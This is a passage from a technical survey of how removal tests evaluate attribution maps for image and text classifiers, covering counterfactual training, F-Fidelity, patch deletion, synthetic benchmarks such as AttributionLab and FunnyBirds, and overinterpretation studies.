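Instead of searching for a better fill, researchers can train the network on randomly masked inputs, so that a later removal test uses a kind of input it was trained on. Unlike the masks in ROAR, random masks do not depend on the explanation under test, so they can't leak the class. For the same reason, researchers can use one network to test every explanation method, even on single predictions.

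### Counterfactual training of text models

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, call training on masked inputs counterfactual training. They tested it on text classifiers, not on convolutional networks. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy that kept the label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words.

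They began by measuring how much word removal disrupts ordinary models. They trained two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, with ten random seeds each, on two tasks. In SNLI, the model judges how two sentences are logically related, and in SST-2 it judges whether a film review is positive. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in five ways:

- replacing each word with a placeholder that the models had met in pretraining
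- stopping the model's attention layers from using the word
- deleting the word and closing the gap
- setting the numbers that represent the word to zero
- filling the gap with words from a language model and averaging the predictions over several fillings

Using the placeholder or blocking attention lowered accuracy the least. With BERT on film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zeros than with the placeholder. With generated words, accuracy was often more than 10 points lower than with the best method, but this comparison was uneven. Because generating words is slow, Hase and colleagues used one random mask per text for that method and a majority vote over ten masks for the others.

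Counterfactual training of BERT on SNLI, with every removal method except generated words, raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice of removal method made almost no difference. Accuracy on intact texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and by at most 1.46 points.

### Why the explanation scores got worse

Hase and colleagues expected the training to change the scores of explanations too. The table gives two scores, in percentage points, for random search, which tries up to about 1,000 random selections of words and keeps the one with the best score. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence without the selected words, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall with only those words, and lower is better.

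| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual training | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, counterfactual training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 87.36 | 84.63 | −1.54 | 15.38 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 55.78 | 31.62 | −0.58 | −2.51 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 42.81 | 26.48 | −17.05 | −12.69 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 32.47 | 18.84 | −1.51 | −1.24 |
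| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 35.29 | 22.19 | −7.42 | −5.97 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 56.11 | 48.98 | −0.91 | 2.70 |

Comprehensiveness got worse on every dataset, by up to 24.16 points. Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the original scores. When a model has not been trained on fragments of text, a search can more easily find a fragment that happens to push the model's confidence close to 0 or 1.

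To see how large this effect could be, suppose a model is 90% confident in its answer on the intact text, and removing a few words lowers this to 70% on average. If the confidence varies between fragments for arbitrary reasons, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the lowest confidence among 1,000 fragments will be around 38%. If training reduces the standard deviation to 2 points, the lowest will be around 64%. The best comprehensiveness score then drops from 52 to 26, although the average effect of removing words has not changed.

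But counterfactual training could also lower comprehensiveness by changing what the model relies on. The masked copies keep their original labels, so the model learns to predict the label without relying on any particular word. Removing the most important words would then change its output less, even if the scores before this training had been accurate.

Sufficiency helps separate these explanations. A model that predicts well from fewer words should get better sufficiency scores, whereas a model that has stopped reacting erratically to fragments should get worse ones. On SNLI, sufficiency got worse by 16.92 points, which supports Hase and colleagues' reading. On BoolQ, where comprehensiveness fell most, sufficiency improved slightly, so the 24-point fall there could have either cause. Integrated Gradients does not search for a good score, so it cannot benefit from fragments that happen to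 score well. Its sufficiency improved on all five datasets for which the paper reports it.

The training also matched the tests only partly. It left 5% to 50% of the words in place, while the comprehensiveness test leaves 50% to 95%. It also selected words at random, which explanations don't do. Hase and colleagues briefly tried training on real explanations, but this took a lot of computation and the explanations kept changing as the model learned. The scores were sometimes similar to those of ordinary models, which suggests that this training had not made the models as robust.

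*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* masks half of each training batch at random rates between 0% and 100%. It then uses a statistical test to compare the model's internal features on texts masked according to an explanation with those on randomly masked validation texts. A clear difference would show that the texts masked according to the explanation are still out of distribution, but the paper acknowledges that finding no difference doesn't prove they are in distribution.

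### F-Fidelity

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, adapted masked training to images, and also tested it on text and sensor data. To keep the test close to the training, they limit how much the test removes:

1. Copy the classifier and train the copy further on images with up to 10% of their pixels set to zero at random.
2. Take the *s* highest-ranked pixels of a test image.
3. Remove a random half of them, but never more than 10% of the image.
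4. Check whether the copy still gives the right label. Repeat 50 times with different random choices and average the results.
5. Do the same with the pixels that the explanation did not select.

For an image with *N* pixels, step 3 therefore removes

min(*s*/2, *N*/10)

pixels. A CIFAR-100 image has 1,024. If the explanation selects 100 of them, the test removes 50, but if it selects 600, the test removes only 102 instead of 300.

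A small ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had 73.2% accuracy on intact images and 41.8% when 10% of the pixels were masked at random. A copy fine-tuned on masked images had 73.1% accuracy on intact images and 73.0% on masked ones. The remaining 90% of the pixels were therefore enough for a closely related network to classify the images almost as accurately as the original network did with every pixel intact.

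Zheng and colleagues checked the test using explanations whose correct order they knew. They took an attribution map and made five worse versions by adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% noise. A good test should rank the six maps from least to most noisy. In the table, 1 means removing the top-ranked pixels recovered this order perfectly, and −1 means it reversed the order. "Partial removal" removes a random half of the selected pixels but uses the original network.

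| Map and dataset | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LayerCAM (a relative of Grad-CAM), CIFAR-100 | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |

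F-Fidelity was the best or joint best test in every row. On CIFAR-100, plain removal and ROAR scored noisier versions of the Grad-CAM map higher. For plain removal, a likely reason is that noise scatters the top-ranked pixels, and scattered holes can disrupt an ordinary network more than a compact hole does. Zheng and colleagues attribute ROAR's poor results to leakage and possibly to incomplete training.

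Partial removal recovered the order perfectly in three of the five cases without fine-tuning, so much of the improvement comes from removing fewer pixels. Fine-tuning made a difference in the other two cases, where F-Fidelity's results were also imperfect. All four tests recovered the order perfectly in all five cases when they removed pixels outside the explanation instead.

Distinguishing a map from a noisier copy of itself is also easier than most real comparisons. A test that does this correctly may still rank two explanation methods incorrectly when one produces compact regions and the other produces scattered pixels.

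Masked training seems less necessary for text when few words are removed. Masking 10% of the words lowered a small transformer's accuracy on film reviews from 80.9% to 73.3%, and that of an LSTM, an older type of network, from 82.5% to 79.8%. Removing words without masked training still ranked the noisy explanations of these models almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend simpler tests for models that tolerate masking, and suggest measuring accuracy on randomly masked inputs before choosing a test.

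### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse and colleagues avoid the remaining mismatch between training and test masks by using only 16 masks. They divide each ImageNet photograph into a 4-by-4 grid and train the network for 30 more epochs (passes through the training set). In half of the training images, they replace one randomly chosen patch with the average colour. The test removes each of the 16 patches in turn, so the network has already seen every test mask about equally often during training.

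For each patch, they record how far the logit of the correct class falls, and add up the attribution scores of the pixels in that patch. Their in-domain single-deletion score is the rank correlation between these two lists, averaged over images. Without ties, the rank correlation for *n* patches is

1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a patch's two ranks. Suppose that an image has only four patches, that removing them lowers the logit by 5, 3, 1 and 0, and that their attribution totals are 10, 2, 4 and 1. The map swaps the second and third patches, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

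A deletion curve depends on how quickly a network loses confidence, but this score depends only on the order of the patches. Hesse and colleagues therefore use it to compare networks as well as explanation methods. They evaluated 23 methods, counting variants separately. Two of these are networks designed to be explainable, BagNet-33 and a B-cos version of ResNet-50, which supply their own explanations. The table gives a selection of scores. The other methods in it were all applied to a standard ResNet-50.

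| Method | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BagNet-33 | not tested | 0.797 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | not tested | 0.314 |
| Integrated Gradients, random-noise reference | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated Gradients, average-colour reference | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Gradients, ignoring sign | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.090 | 0.049 |

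On the standard network, Grad-CAM ranked first before fine-tuning, and Integrated Gradients with a random-noise reference ranked first afterwards. Overall, the rankings before and after still had a correlation of 0.89. Removing one patch in 16 changes an image only mildly, so the network's unfamiliarity with masked images could distort the original ranking less than in a full deletion test.

The choice of fill also mattered little, unlike in the deletion tests in the previous section. When Hesse and colleagues trained and tested with random noise instead of the average colour, the ranking of methods had a correlation of 0.99 with the original ranking, and with blur the correlation was 0.96. Integrated Gradients scored higher with a random-noise reference than with one that matched the test's fill.

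More accurate networks had lower explanation scores. BagNet-33 classified 68.4% of intact photographs correctly after fine-tuning, compared with 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 82.7% for the transformer ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 had lower explanation scores than ResNet-50. Scores also fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers. Removing batch normalisation from ResNet-50 raised the scores of all the methods tested and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

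This trade-off partly reflects what the test measures. BagNet classifies small patches of the image separately and averages the results, so removing one patch shows almost exactly what it contributed. Deeper networks combine distant parts of the image. As with the two bicycle wheels, removing one of two interchangeable parts changes little, so the test penalises a map that highlights both. Hesse and colleagues accept that deleting single patches ignores such combinations, and argue that every simple explanation must leave something out.

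An explanation that removed each patch and recorded the fall in the logit would score exactly 1 on any network, because that is how the test defines importance. This matters for newer methods that also use removal. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) uses the score to evaluate explanations of ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 on more than 7,000 photographs each. The paper's audit confirmed that the deletion effects stored for its method were identical to those the test uses as the correct answer. A high score for a ranking based on those effects would therefore be little evidence of the method's quality. For a second benchmark, made of artificial bird images, the paper uses two fills that the method had not seen.

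### Explaining a different network

The main objection to all these tests is that they measure the fine-tuned network, while the user wanted to know about the original. Hase and colleagues themselves point out that a model trained on masked inputs would be a different model with a different training distribution.

The pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals by a metal token on the X-ray could be fine-tuned with light or heavy masking. Hiding one patch in 16 in half of the images removes the token from about one image in 32, so the network can mostly keep relying on it. Hiding 80% of every image removes the token four times out of five, so the network has to learn to use the lungs. In a removal test on this second network, hiding the token could hardly change the predictions, even though the original network relied on it entirely.

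The F-Fidelity experiments fit this reasoning. As Zheng and colleagues masked more pixels during fine-tuning, the copy handled masked images better but agreed less often with the original network. They chose 10% as a compromise. In the examples they show, Grad-CAM highlights similar regions in both networks at that level of masking.

Hesse and colleagues compared the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50 more systematically. The two models' confidence in the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Their Grad-CAM maps differed by 0.047, compared with 0.193 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Randomly chosen filters in the last convolutional layer also responded most strongly to much the same photographs before and after fine-tuning.

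These results make it unlikely that the network's reasoning changed completely, but two different architectures are a lenient comparison. Training a ResNet-50 for another 30 epochs without masks would show how much of the 0.049 comes from the masks. The comparison of maps also relies on Grad-CAM, which scored only 0.236 on the fine-tuned network.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of language models, sets out three increasingly strict requirements for a stand-in model: similar predictions, similar responses when parts of the input are removed, and similar internal mechanisms. Similar confidences meet only the first. The second is hard to meet here because researchers fine-tune the network specifically to change its response to removal. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (2026) makes the more general point that a stand-in model may reason differently from the original even if it performs almost as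 well.

The objection also makes the drop in Grad-CAM's score ambiguous. Fine-tuning lowered the score from 0.342 to 0.236, which could mean either that unfamiliar patches had inflated the earlier score or that Grad-CAM describes the new network less well.

### Auditing a model and building one

The objection is most serious when someone has to audit a model that is already in use. A hospital that wants to know whether its pneumonia classifier uses the metal token needs an answer about that classifier rather than a fine-tuned copy. The auditor also may not be able to fine-tune it. As Sridhar and colleagues note, methods that need retraining don't work for models available only through a company's online interface. The objection applies even to MCal, though less strongly, since MCal changes only the model's outputs.

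A fine-tuned copy can still give an auditor some evidence about the original. Random masking discourages a network from relying on one small cue, so if the copy still fails when the token is hidden, the original probably relied on the token too. If the copy works without the token, the original may or may not have relied on it, and the auditor would have to test the original another way, for example on real X-rays taken without a token.

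Someone building a new model can avoid this objection by deploying the model trained on masked inputs, a solution that *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* states most clearly. The model being tested is then the one that makes the decisions, so it doesn't matter whether an ordinarily trained version would have reasoned differently. In the paper's experiments, explanations that work by masking words were also consistently more faithful after this training, because they no longer depended on unfamiliar text.

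Training on masked inputs can raise or lower accuracy. Hesse and colleagues' ResNet-50 gained 0.8 points on intact photographs, possibly because of the extra training. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, a small vision transformer lost 3.3 points on CIFAR-100.

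## Checking removal tests on networks whose reasoning is known

Most of the experiments described so far judge a removal test without knowing what the network relies on. Zheng and colleagues partly avoided this problem by adding noise to attribution maps, which gave them a known order of quality. Other researchers build networks or images for which they know the relevant pixels in advance. They can then compare attribution maps with those pixels. They can also check a removal test by ranking several explanation methods with this comparison and with the test, then seeing whether the two rankings agree.

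Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, separate the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence the model's output. If a researcher draws squares and circles on a plain background, the shape determines the label, but a network might tell them apart by the corners alone. To test whether an explanation is faithful, the researcher needs to know which features influenced the network, and these are not always obvious from how the images were labelled.

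### A network with hand-set weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, removed this uncertainty by choosing every weight of a convolutional network themselves. The network reports which of several target colours covers the most pixels. Each image has patches of the target colours on a dark grey background, whose red, green and blue values are always 20. The network works as follows:

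1. For each target colour, small groups of units check whether a pixel's red, green and blue values are exactly right. To check for the value 5, for example, a group works out whether the value is above 4 (1 for yes, 0 for no) and subtracts whether it is above 5. A value of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and a value of 6 gives 1 − 1 = 0.
2. Another unit adds the three results, subtracts 2 and sets negative values to zero. The result is 1 only if all three values match.
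3. Convolutional layers add up the matches for each colour across the image.
4. The softmax turns these counts into confidences.

Each colour's logit is therefore the number of pixels of that colour. Every pixel in a patch matters, and all pixels of one colour matter equally. Pixels of the predicted colour raise confidence in it, pixels of the other target colours lower it, and the background has no effect. This follows from the weights, so it needs no experimental check.

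Zhang and colleagues scored attribution maps by how much of their total fell on the relevant pixels and how much of the relevant area they covered. Integrated Gradients passed when its reference image was the true background colour but failed when it was black, although the two colours differ by only 20 steps out of 255. This is probably because background pixels differ from a black reference and can therefore receive scores.

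### The unseen data effect

This network ignores any colour it does not recognise, so it treats a blacked-out region of the image as blank. Trained networks do not behave like this. To imitate them, Zhang and colleagues added channels that switch on wherever a pixel has neither a target colour nor the background colour. Random connections link these channels to the counting layers, so unfamiliar colours change the counts in arbitrary ways. The researchers call this the unseen data effect.

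In a hypothetical image with 5 red and 3 blue pixels, the network's confidence in red is 0.88. Replacing two red pixels with a colour that the network ignores leaves 3 of each, and confidence drops to 0.50. If the extra channels add 1 to the blue count for every black pixel, painting two background pixels black gives counts of 5 and 5, and confidence also drops to 0.50. With black as the replacement colour, a map that wrongly ranks the background first therefore produces the same drop as a correct map does with the ignored colour.

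Zhang and colleagues ranked explanation methods by their agreement with the known relevant pixels, and then by three removal tests. One of these, Sensitivity-N, removes random groups of pixels and checks whether the change in output matches the sum of their attribution scores. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's ranking and the true one:

| Test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network with the unseen data effect |
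| --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With the unseen data effect, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the true ranking. Insertion may have been affected most because it starts from an image made entirely of fill.

Agreement was imperfect even when the network ignored unfamiliar colours, but this could happen without any fault in the tests. Insertion and deletion use only the order of the pixels, whereas the comparison with the right answer also uses the size of their scores. Two maps that rank the pixels in the same order get the same deletion score, even if one gives far more of its total to the background. The fall in agreement from one version of the network to the other is better evidence of a fault, because the versions differ only in how they respond to unfamiliar colours.

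We can infer little about trained networks from the size of that fall, because Zhang and colleagues chose how the extra channels act. They also analysed only about seven explanation methods. In a ranking of seven, moving one method from first place to fifth lowers a perfect correlation to 0.64.

The imitation is also crude. If the target colour has a red value of 255, this network treats a pixel with a red value of 254 as just as unfamiliar as a bright green one. Blurring would therefore create unfamiliar colours wherever two patches meet, although Jain and colleagues found that blur biased trained networks less than black did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, and they use it only to detect failures. A method that fails on it is not reliable for every network of this kind, but one that passes may still fail elsewhere. Likewise, the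 experiment shows that unfamiliar values alone can ruin a removal test's ranking, but it does not measure how often this happens in practice.

### Simulated scenes with a known rule

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, trained their networks in the usual way but controlled the images. Each image is 64 pixels wide, with a black background and up to three white objects in random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. There are 12 combinations, including those without a letter. The researchers labelled the combinations by one of seven rules. Under one rule, the label is 1 if both boxes are present and 0 otherwise. Under another, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter if not.

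Kim and colleagues checked that a network had learned the rule by testing it on new images of every combination the rule covers, and found near-perfect accuracy. Many combinations differ by a single object, so the test shows which objects change the answer. A network that used the letter when it should have used the boxes would have failed on some of them. The test doesn't show which part of a box or letter the network uses. Five of the seven rules also leave some combinations undefined, and the network's behaviour on those is unknown.

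Kim and colleagues counted an attribution map as successful if more than half of its total score fell on the right objects. When the rule depended on one object, most methods passed on average, but plain gradients and SmoothGrad did not. When it depended on several objects, only one method succeeded on all the combinations they examined, and only under the rule about both boxes. Integrated Gradients was among the best methods, but it highlighted essentially every object regardless of the rule. Results were worse when the researchers replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums.

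The study did not evaluate removal tests, but its scenes show a limit of these tests that is unrelated to unfamiliar inputs. Painting a box black in these images produces another ordinary scene, so the input stays familiar. When the rule requires both boxes, a scene with only the large box gets the answer 0 because the small box is missing. Removing the large box, the only object there is to remove, leaves the answer at 0. A removal test would therefore assign no importance to anything in the picture, although the answer depended on the absence of the small box.

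### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) used computer graphics to make removal look natural. They invented 50 bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images. To remove a beak, they rendered the scene again without it, so the image showed whatever was behind the beak and they didn't have to fill in any pixels.

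They also made such pictures familiar to the network by removing up to five parts at random from the birds in half of the training images. A bird with missing parts can belong to several species, so the network learned to give equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts.

A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds, which shows that the task is solvable. Birds without any of the five parts could not be classified better than chance, so the backgrounds do not reveal the species.

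Hesse and colleagues define a part's importance as the drop in the correct species' logit when they remove that part. They measure this on the network itself, so it applies even if the network did not learn the species as intended. It is also a removal test, but one without a fill and with familiar inputs. They then compare the order of the parts by importance with their order in the attribution map:

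Correctness = ½ + ½ × average rank correlation

A score of 1 means that the orders always match, and 0.5 means that they are unrelated on average.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (transformer) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Gradient × input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The best score for ResNet-50 in the table, 0.59, corresponds to a correlation of only 0.18. Yet Integrated Gradients was good at finding a set of important parts. When Hesse and colleagues kept only the parts the method marked as important, ResNet-50 gave the same answer for 94% of the birds. When they removed those parts, the answer changed for 88%. They conclude that either existing methods tend to find the important areas but cannot reliably measure how important each one is, or an attribution map is too simple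 to describe the model.

Redundancy may explain part of the problem. Nine kinds of tail and six kinds of wings make 54 combinations, so on average fewer than one of the other 49 species shares both with a given bird. If the tail and wings are visible, the species will often still be identifiable without the beak. Removing any one of several parts may then have only a small effect, and ranking the parts by these effects means little. The two bicycle wheels pose the same problem, and making the inputs familiar does not solve it.

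### A planted cue

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) add a known pattern to some of the real photographs in a training set and give all of those photographs the same label, whatever they show. A network trained on this set learns to give that label whenever the pattern is present.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-34 trained this way gave the planted label to 99.8% of test pictures with the pattern, while a network trained without the pattern almost never did, so the pattern changes the answer. The two networks had similar accuracies on unmarked photographs, 71.7% and 72.4%.

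Every marked picture also has an unmarked copy. The test replaces the highest-ranked pixels of the marked picture with the same pixels from the copy, so nobody has to choose a fill value. One of the scores measures how much of the pattern's influence on the planted label remains:

Remaining influence = (logit after replacement − logit without pattern) / (logit with pattern − logit without pattern)

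If the planted label has a logit of 12 with the pattern, 2 in the unmarked picture and 4 after the replacement, the remaining influence is (4 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.2. Subtracting the logit for the unmarked picture corrects for any evidence for the planted label that the picture already contained.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully prevent unfamiliar inputs. The network was trained on pictures with the whole pattern or none of it, while a half-restored picture contains fragments. It is also uncertain which parts of the pattern the network uses. If it relies on one corner, a correct map will highlight only that corner and do badly on the score that measures how much of the pattern the map covers. Replacing that corner would still restore the original label, so the scores based on the network's output are safer.

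Of the nine explanation methods, those that score individual pixels generally did better than Grad-CAM and a related method. This may be partly because the cue was a fine pattern, which a coarse heatmap cannot follow. SmoothGrad was among the best at locating the pattern, although it did badly on Kim and colleagues' scenes. Yang and colleagues also found that results depended on whether they ignored the signs of the scores and whether they explained logits or confidences. They left ImageNet out of the tests with nearly invisible patterns because even a random map could easily undo the pattern's effect.

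### Recent uses and disagreements

Kim, Hesse and Yang and their colleagues used their benchmarks to evaluate explanations, whereas *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) used FunnyBirds and a new dataset to evaluate removal tests. The new dataset's images show filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class uses the same set of backgrounds, so they give no clue to the shape. The researchers ran several tests on ten explanation methods and four networks, and compared the scores with how well the methods' maps matched the shapes and with the methods' overall FunnyBirds scores.

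Average Drop, a popular test, agreed least with the right answers on both datasets. It multiplies the picture by the attribution map and measures how far confidence falls, so a map that highlights everything equally gets a perfect score. A map with the value 0.5 almost everywhere also did well on ImageNet photographs, presumably because the networks could still recognise them at half brightness. ROAD, which uses the noisy linear fill, gave this map a low score and agreed better with the right answers.

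Domeniconi and colleagues also propose a test called ARCC, which combines ROAD with measures of how compact and how stable a map is. ARCC did best on the shapes, but on FunnyBirds it did not differ significantly from ROAD. Many of the shapes are very small, so a test that rewards compact maps may have an advantage on that dataset.

Other researchers have extended FunnyBirds or used it to support new methods. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, so that setting a part to zero makes it the same as the background. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained only its last layers on the silhouettes, so silhouettes with or without missing parts were in distribution only for those layers. For tables of numbers, they lowered a feature by one step out of 100. This keeps the input valid but measures sensitivity to a small change, much like Nieradzik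 and colleagues' adversarial test.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses FunnyBirds alongside ordinary removal tests to evaluate a method that explains predictions through visual concepts such as "yellow beak". The method weights each concept by how far confidence falls when the concept's region is set to zero. FunnyBirds also measures importance by removal, which may help the method's score.

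### When the intended cue is not the learned one

Domeniconi and colleagues' networks identified about 99% of the shapes correctly, which the researchers reasonably take as a sign that the networks relied on the shapes and not the background. But the researchers' answer key marks the entire shape as relevant. If a network recognises squares by their corners, a map that highlights only the corners is faithful but matches the key poorly.

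Zhang and colleagues describe a network that did not use everything its designers intended it to use. They trained it on just two pictures, one with a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, the other with two circles. The network classified both pictures correctly. It was still always right when shown only the edge objects, but did no better than guessing when shown only the central ones. They conclude that it had completely ignored the centre.

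Training on only two pictures is an extreme case, so this example does not show how common the problem is. The conclusion also depends on a removal test, and the network had never seen a picture with one object missing. Its failure on the central objects could therefore be partly due to the unfamiliar input. The experiment does show that the edge objects were enough for a correct answer, so perfect accuracy does not prove that a network uses every cue its designers provided.

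*XAI-Units* (2025) argues that right answers derived from a synthetic dataset are trustworthy only when researchers also build the model by hand. FunnyBirds is a partial exception because Hesse and colleagues measure importance on the trained network. Benchmarks that compare maps with an object's outline are more exposed to error because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, the model may rely on something outside the object.

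Setting a network's weights by hand makes its reasoning known, but does not show how trained networks fail. AttributionLab's random connections do not imitate learned associations, such as the one ResNet-50 learned between black squares and crossword puzzles. FunnyBirds uses trained networks, but their training images included ones with missing parts, so good results there do not show that a removal test would work on a network trained only on complete images. A more direct way to estimate how much unfamiliarity distorts ordinary pixel-removal tests would be to train the same network on FunnyBirds with and without missing parts, then run the tests on both versions.

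## Small pixel subsets that keep a confident prediction

In most of the experiments so far, a network's odd response to masked images made it harder to tell what the network relies on. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, argue that such responses can also reveal a real fault. They found that convolutional networks can stay highly confident when given only small sets of scattered pixels that mean nothing to people. They use the term overinterpretation for cases where parts of an image serve as strong evidence for a class even though they contain nothing a person would connect with it.

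### Searching for a sufficient subset

The search builds on sufficient input subsets, an idea from *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels *S* for which

*f*(*x*ₛ) ≥ τ

Here *f* is the network's confidence in the class it originally predicted, *x*ₛ is the image with every pixel outside *S* replaced by the dataset average, and τ is a chosen threshold.

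For the small CIFAR-10 photographs, Carter and colleagues mask each remaining pixel in turn, permanently remove the one whose loss lowers confidence least, and repeat. An ImageNet photograph with 89,401 pixels would need about 4 billion runs of the network, so they developed a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS:

1. Start with the whole photograph.
2. Compute the gradient of the confidence with respect to the mask. This estimates, for every pixel at once, how masking it would change the confidence.
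3. Mask the 100 pixels with the highest values, which are the ones whose loss should raise confidence most or lower it least.
4. Recompute the gradient on the partly masked image, and repeat until every pixel is masked.
5. Restore the groups of pixels in reverse order, starting with the last group removed.
6. Stop when the confidence reaches the threshold.

If four pixels have mask gradients of 0.02, −0.01, −0.05 and −0.30 and the search removes two at a time, it first removes the pixels with gradients of 0.02 and −0.01. By the chain rule, a pixel's mask gradient is the negative of its gradient × input score, so the search repeatedly removes the pixels with the lowest scores. It needs about 900 gradient calculations per photograph. The subset it returns always reaches the threshold, because step 6 checks this on the network itself, but a smaller subset may also reach it.

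### Confident predictions that people cannot follow

On CIFAR-10, three convolutional networks remained at least 99% confident with an average of 2.2% to 2.5% of an image's pixels, or about 24 of 1,024. On ImageNet, Inception v3 remained at least 90% confident with an average of 9.1%. These averages include only images on which the network was already that confident. In an ImageNet photo of a pizza, the subset lay mostly on the plate's outline and the table, and in one of a traffic light, it consisted of pixels in the sky.

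Carter and colleagues also kept a fixed share of each image's pixels, choosing those that survived longest in the search. They showed four people 100 of these reduced CIFAR-10 images. With 5% of the pixels visible, people chose the right one of ten classes 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Their accuracy rose to 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half.

The networks did far better. In the table, "selected" pixels are the ones left at the end of the search, 5% of each CIFAR-10 image and 10% of each ImageNet image. The last two columns are for new networks trained and tested only on images reduced to such pixels.

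| Network and dataset | Whole images | Selected pixels | Random pixels | New network, selected pixels | New network, random pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.2% | 73.9% | 0.8% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
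| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 45.1% | 0.3% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

The new networks, trained on the reduced training images, classified unseen reduced test images, often nearly as well as ordinary networks classify whole ones. This is the main evidence that high confidence on a nearly empty image is not just a quirk of one network's weights. Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels are valid statistical signals in the datasets, and that training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them.

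The results with random pixels support part of this conclusion more cleanly, because a random mask carries no information about the class. The roughly 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 must come from the colours of about 51 scattered pixels. The 64.5% for Inception v3 is close to what Hooker and colleagues had found with ResNet-50.

None of this shows that the original network uses these signals when it sees a whole photograph. The networks trained on selected pixels seem to have learned something quite different from the originals. When Carter and colleagues tested them on whole CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet20 and ResNet18 got about 21% right and VGG16 got 42%. The researchers acknowledge that such a network may not rely on the same features as one trained on whole images.

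### Accuracy depends on which network chose the pixels

The search uses the original network's prediction to decide which pixels to keep, so the choice of pixels may itself encode the prediction. There are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, far more than the ten needed to represent ten classes.

Carter and colleagues ran the search on the class the network predicted, rather than the correct class, so that the subsets of misclassified images would not reveal the correct label. But the subsets can still reveal the predicted class, which is correct about 95% of the time for ResNet18.

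One of their own controls suggests that this happened. They trained each type of network on pixels that another type had selected:

| Network that selected the pixels | Its accuracy on whole images | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

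They read these results as evidence that the subsets contain no features specific to one model. But accuracy depends almost entirely on which network selected the pixels, rather than which one was trained on them. ResNet20 was even more accurate with the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 chose (94.9%) than with whole photographs (92.5%). The simplest explanation is that the new networks learned to infer ResNet18's prediction from the pixels it chose.

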